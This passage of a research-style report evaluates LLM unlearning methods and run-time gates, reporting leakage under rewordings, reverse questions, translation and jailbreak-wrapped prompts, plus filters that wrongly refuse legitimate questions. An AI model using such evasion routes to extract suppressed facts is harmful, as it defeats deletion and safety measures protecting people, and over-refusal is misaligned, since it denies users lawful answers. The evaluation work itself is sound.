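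These bounds also treat the facts as interchangeable, which they aren't in the invented result. Each fact got only 20 queries, and 20 clean answers about one patient are compatible with a leakage rate of up to 14% for that patient. Assuming the worst about every patient would be unfair when all 200 came out clean, but the test can't firmly rule out one bad case. A practical compromise is to test every fact with 20 rewordings, then use several hundred more on the facts that leaked and on those where the model still gives the correct answer a high probability.

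Asking more questions of one kind doesn't make up for leaving out another kind. Peleg and colleagues used only direct questions to train models to unlearn the *Challenger* disaster, then compared a narrow test with a wider one. The table gives Llama 3.2 3B's worst-case leakage on each kind of question, and its accuracy on the closest facts it was supposed to keep, such as the year of the shuttle's first flight.

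| Method | Direct questions | Direct and indirect questions | Reverse questions | Accuracy on the closest retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 92% | 92% | 100% | 44% |
| GradDiff | 0% | 12% | 8% | 0% |
| NPO | 16% | 28% | 92% | 16% |
| PDU | 12% | 24% | 92% | 12% |
| RMU | 4% | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| JensUn++ | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |

After unlearning with RMU, the model nearly passes on direct questions, but it reveals four fifths of the facts when a question refers to "the disaster of January 1986" instead of naming the shuttle. Asking more direct questions would not have exposed this leakage.

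Whether reverse questions belong in the test depends on what the person asking is likely to know already. Someone who asks which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff already has the number that the model was meant to unlearn, so a correct answer may reveal little. But a stranger who asks "Who lives at 14 Weir Lane?" learns a name he didn't have. This is a reason to specify who is asking before deciding whether to include reverse questions.

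### What a stricter mark costs

As the last column of the table shows, every method lost at least 28 percentage points on the closest retained facts, and three of the five lost everything. On a general-knowledge test, where the original model scored 86%, GradDiff fell to 64%, but the other four methods scored between 84% and 87%. If the evaluator checks only general knowledge, a developer can meet a strict leakage mark by destroying the model's knowledge of the surrounding subject.

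Some of the damage is triggered by particular words, whatever they mean in context. When Peleg and colleagues asked which letter in the word "Challenger" is the first to appear twice, almost every unlearned model gave a wrong answer or gibberish. With RMU, the capitalised word triggered the damage wherever it appeared, but the lower-case word did not. A model that has unlearned a man named Baker could presumably start to make mistakes about bakers, or at least about other people called Baker.

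Better training data can reduce the damage, though. Peleg and colleagues reran the same methods with a wider set of training questions. The forget set now included reverse questions, and the retain set included questions about closely related topics and harmless uses of the topic's vocabulary. GradDiff's worst-case leakage over all question types fell from 16% to 4%, while its average score on the retained questions rose from 23.8% to 45.2%, against 51.1% before unlearning. PDU also improved on both measures. NPO's leakage fell from 96% to 12%, with almost no change in its score on the retained questions. RMU still leaked everything. So part of the damage that seems to come from forgetting comes from training data that doesn't show the model what to forget and what to keep.

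JensUn++ came closest to avoiding the trade-off. It trains the model to refuse naturally, even after it has begun the old answer, and to match the original model on the retain set. After unlearning all four topics, worst-case leakage was 3% on both Llama 3.2 3B and Ministral 3B, and attacks such as role-play or asking in French added at most two percentage points for any method. But accuracy on the closest retained facts still fell by 2.7 to 9.4 points across three models. On Ministral 3B it fell from 38.7% to 29.3%, a relative drop of about a quarter.

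A deletion test should also include reading some of the wrong answers the model gives in place of the forgotten ones, because a person who asks for deletion is hardly better off if the model replaces an embarrassing fact with a made-up one. After unlearning the four topics, the GradDiff model gave gibberish in 84% of its replies to forget-set questions, and the PDU model did in 80%. In one example, the NPO and GradDiff models answered a question about Spears with false and damaging claims about her.

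Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, measured the same trade-off with UGBench, a benchmark that goes beyond ordinary rewording. If a model unlearns that Prince William is Prince Charles's son, UGBench also includes questions about the son of "Charles Philip Arthur George", William's father, and the birthday of Charles's son. The researchers tested 13 existing methods on small and medium-sized open models and compared the resulting models with ones trained only on the retain set.

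The existing methods made the model forget very little. On reworded Harry Potter questions, LLaMA2 7B's answers still had a word overlap of 84 or more out of 100 with the correct ones after every method, against 41 for the never-trained model. This is partly because Wang and colleagues adjusted each method's learning rate to keep the models about equally useful, so the comparison doesn't show whether a method could have removed more with a greater loss of usefulness.

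The paper's own method, PERMU, adds noise to the words in a question that the model relies on most, usually the name. It then trains the model to imitate its reply to the noisy question, shifted further from its original answer. On the TOFU split that removes 5% of the invented authors, the average probability of the correct answer to a reworded question fell to 32%, against 53% for the best existing method and 12% for a model never trained on the removed authors. Word overlap on the retain set fell to 83, while most other methods stayed around 95 and the never-trained model scored 92.

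PERMU still got the highest combined utility score of all the methods. That score also covers questions about real authors and world facts, and PERMU's good results there made up for its losses on the other invented authors. An evaluator who sets a mark for damage should therefore set it on the neighbours alone.

Even PERMU did poorly on questions that needed further reasoning, such as the birthday. On a small model, its overlap with the correct answers was 86, against 49 for a model never trained on the forget set. Every method in the study would fail a pass mark that required the model to reveal nothing a person could infer from the forget set.

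There is reason to expect damage to fall on neighbouring examples whatever the method. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) defines collateral forgetting as damage to other examples that retraining would have avoided. It proves that, for gradient ascent in a simple linear model, the excess error concentrates on examples that the model represents in a similar direction to the forgotten one. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) measures the same pattern in a language model and gives the nearby examples more weight in training to counter it.

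Su (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, found that the damage also reaches other domains, though it weakens with distance in meaning from the forget set. Su could partly predict the damage before unlearning by comparing the forget set with the questions the model should keep answering. A developer could use this comparison to reject a forget set before unlearning starts, and an evaluator could use it to pick the retain questions most likely to show harm.

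A strict pass mark therefore harms other users much more for some material than for the rest. Almost no useful facts are closely related to Marta Kell's house number, so requiring zero leaks does other users very little harm. A famous novel has thousands of related facts, including its plot, its critics and its place in history. Making a model forget those too would block lawful discussion of the book without protecting anything the novelist owns. Forgetting related facts would also do harm in Ilse Brandt's case, because her resignation as mayor belongs in any honest answer about Ostermere's politics.

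The pass mark is hardest to set for hazardous knowledge, because the harmless knowledge close to it is valuable and a leak could do serious harm. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the usual methods work when the target is isolated, as with TOFU's fictitious authors, but severely damage nearby harmless tasks when hazardous and benign knowledge overlap. For example, a doctor treating a poisoning needs much of the same knowledge as the poisoner. It is probably best to apply the strict mark to a short list of facts that would give real help to someone planning harm, and to set a separate limit on damage to the rest of the subject.

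### Gates and refusals at run time

If changing the parameters does this much damage, a developer may prefer to leave them alone and intercept the questions instead. Two methods from 2026 do this and still work well when somebody rewords the question.

In *ICCU*, Pan and Wang (2026) sort the forget set into topics and have a language model write a readable refusal rule for each one, such as a rule against detailed instructions for making hazardous agents. The developer can then discard the forget set. A program compares the meaning of each incoming question with the topics and lets the question through if none is close. Otherwise, a language model reads the nearest rules and decides whether to refuse.

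On paraphrased TOFU questions, the filter refused 94% to 95% of those it should have refused, almost the same as for the original wording. It also refused 1% to 10% of the questions it should have answered. The 10% came from the smallest split, in which the developer wants to block 40 questions and keep 3,960, so the filter would wrongly refuse about 380 questions to block 40. A method that leaves the model's parameters alone can therefore still harm neighbouring questions, although this one preserved general ability much better than RMU did. On the hazardous-knowledge benchmark, Qwen3 14B scored 73% on general knowledge with the filter, against 75% originally and 60% after RMU.

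A simpler filter, a classifier trained on examples of both kinds of question, refused 92% to 95% of the paraphrased forget questions, about as many as ICCU. When Pan and Wang put the questions in Russian, the classifier refused at most 20% and ICCU at least 94%. An evaluator who tried only English paraphrases would have rated the two about equal.

Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, present GUARD-IT, which uses a gate but does not make the model refuse. If a question resembles the forget set closely enough, GUARD-IT rotates the model's internal signal at one early layer away from the forgotten topic before the model answers. Every other question goes through the unmodified model. Paraphrasing the questions made no measurable difference, which is unsurprising because the gate relies on a program trained to put texts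 on the same topic close together whatever their wording. Turani and colleagues tested paraphrases only on a 1-billion-parameter model and TOFU's smallest split.

"No worse under paraphrase" is not the same as "no leaks". In another of their tests, the gate fired on 86% of the forget questions in their plain form and 74% when the questions came wrapped in jailbreak prompts. It fired on only 1% of unrelated questions. The rest of the forget questions reached a model that had forgotten nothing. For any gate, the leakage rate is

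g × b + (1 − g) × a,

where g is the share of reworded questions that the gate catches, b is the rate at which the model still reveals the answer when the gate has caught the question, and a is the rate for the unmodified model. If a is 90% and b is zero, a gate that catches 86% leaves a leakage of about 13%, and one that catches 94% leaves about 5%. An evaluator should measure all three numbers, and check whether the same facts slip through every time.

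The rate b depends on what happens behind the gate. When Turani and colleagues kept their gate but replaced the rotation with an instruction to refuse, the answers on the smallest split still had a word overlap of 0.80 with the forgotten ones, compared with 0.50 for the rotation. An instruction in the prompt appears to be a much weaker measure than a program that discards the answer. The rotation also leaks, since one sample answer they print, from an 8-billion-parameter model, correctly gives the occupations of an author's parents, which the model was meant to forget.

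GUARD-IT also comes closer to the never-trained reference than refusal does. On TOFU's smallest split, which has 40 questions, a statistical test found no significant difference between how GUARD-IT and a never-trained model handled the forget questions, but it did find one on the larger split of 200. The failure on the larger split is more informative, because 40 questions are too few to detect modest differences.

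*Near misses* matter as much as rewordings when testing a gate, because a gate that blocks everything about Ostermere would score perfectly on leakage. *CURaTE* (2026), another real-time method, uses a language model to write a paraphrase of each sentence with the same answer and a similar-looking sentence with a different one. Evaluators could pair their test questions the same way, such as "Where does Marta Kell live?" and "Where does Marta Kell work?"

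Whether run-time suppression can pass depends first on how the model is released. It shouldn't count for a model that anyone can download, whatever the goal, because the user can run the model without the gate. Pan and Wang state that the knowledge stays in the weights. Turani and colleagues limit their method to services that keep the weights private, and add that anyone who removes the stored directions gets the original model back.

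If the company hosts the model, a gate can count towards meeting a deletion request when the complaint is about what strangers can find out and few people inside the company can reach the model. It can't satisfy somebody who objects to the use of her record in training. The gate may also store information about her. A filter rule for refusing questions about Marta Kell's address contains her name, and the directions that GUARD-IT stores come from the forgotten text, so the developer has to protect them as well.

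A gate can also count after a copyright complaint if the dispute is about outputs, as it was in the lyrics agreement with Anthropic. It suits these disputes because the developer can withdraw a single rule if a complaint turns out to be unfounded. But this works only because the lyric is still in the model, so a gate wouldn't satisfy the Munich court. A gate that checks only the question will also miss a verbatim passage given in reply to an innocent question, so the answers need checking too.

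For hazardous knowledge, a leakage rate of 5% per question is far too high unless the company also monitors accounts and closes suspicious ones after a few attempts.

The pass then applies to the whole service, with that gate, threshold and monitoring. If the company changes any of them, the evaluator needs to rerun the test. If the company publishes the weights, the pass no longer applies.
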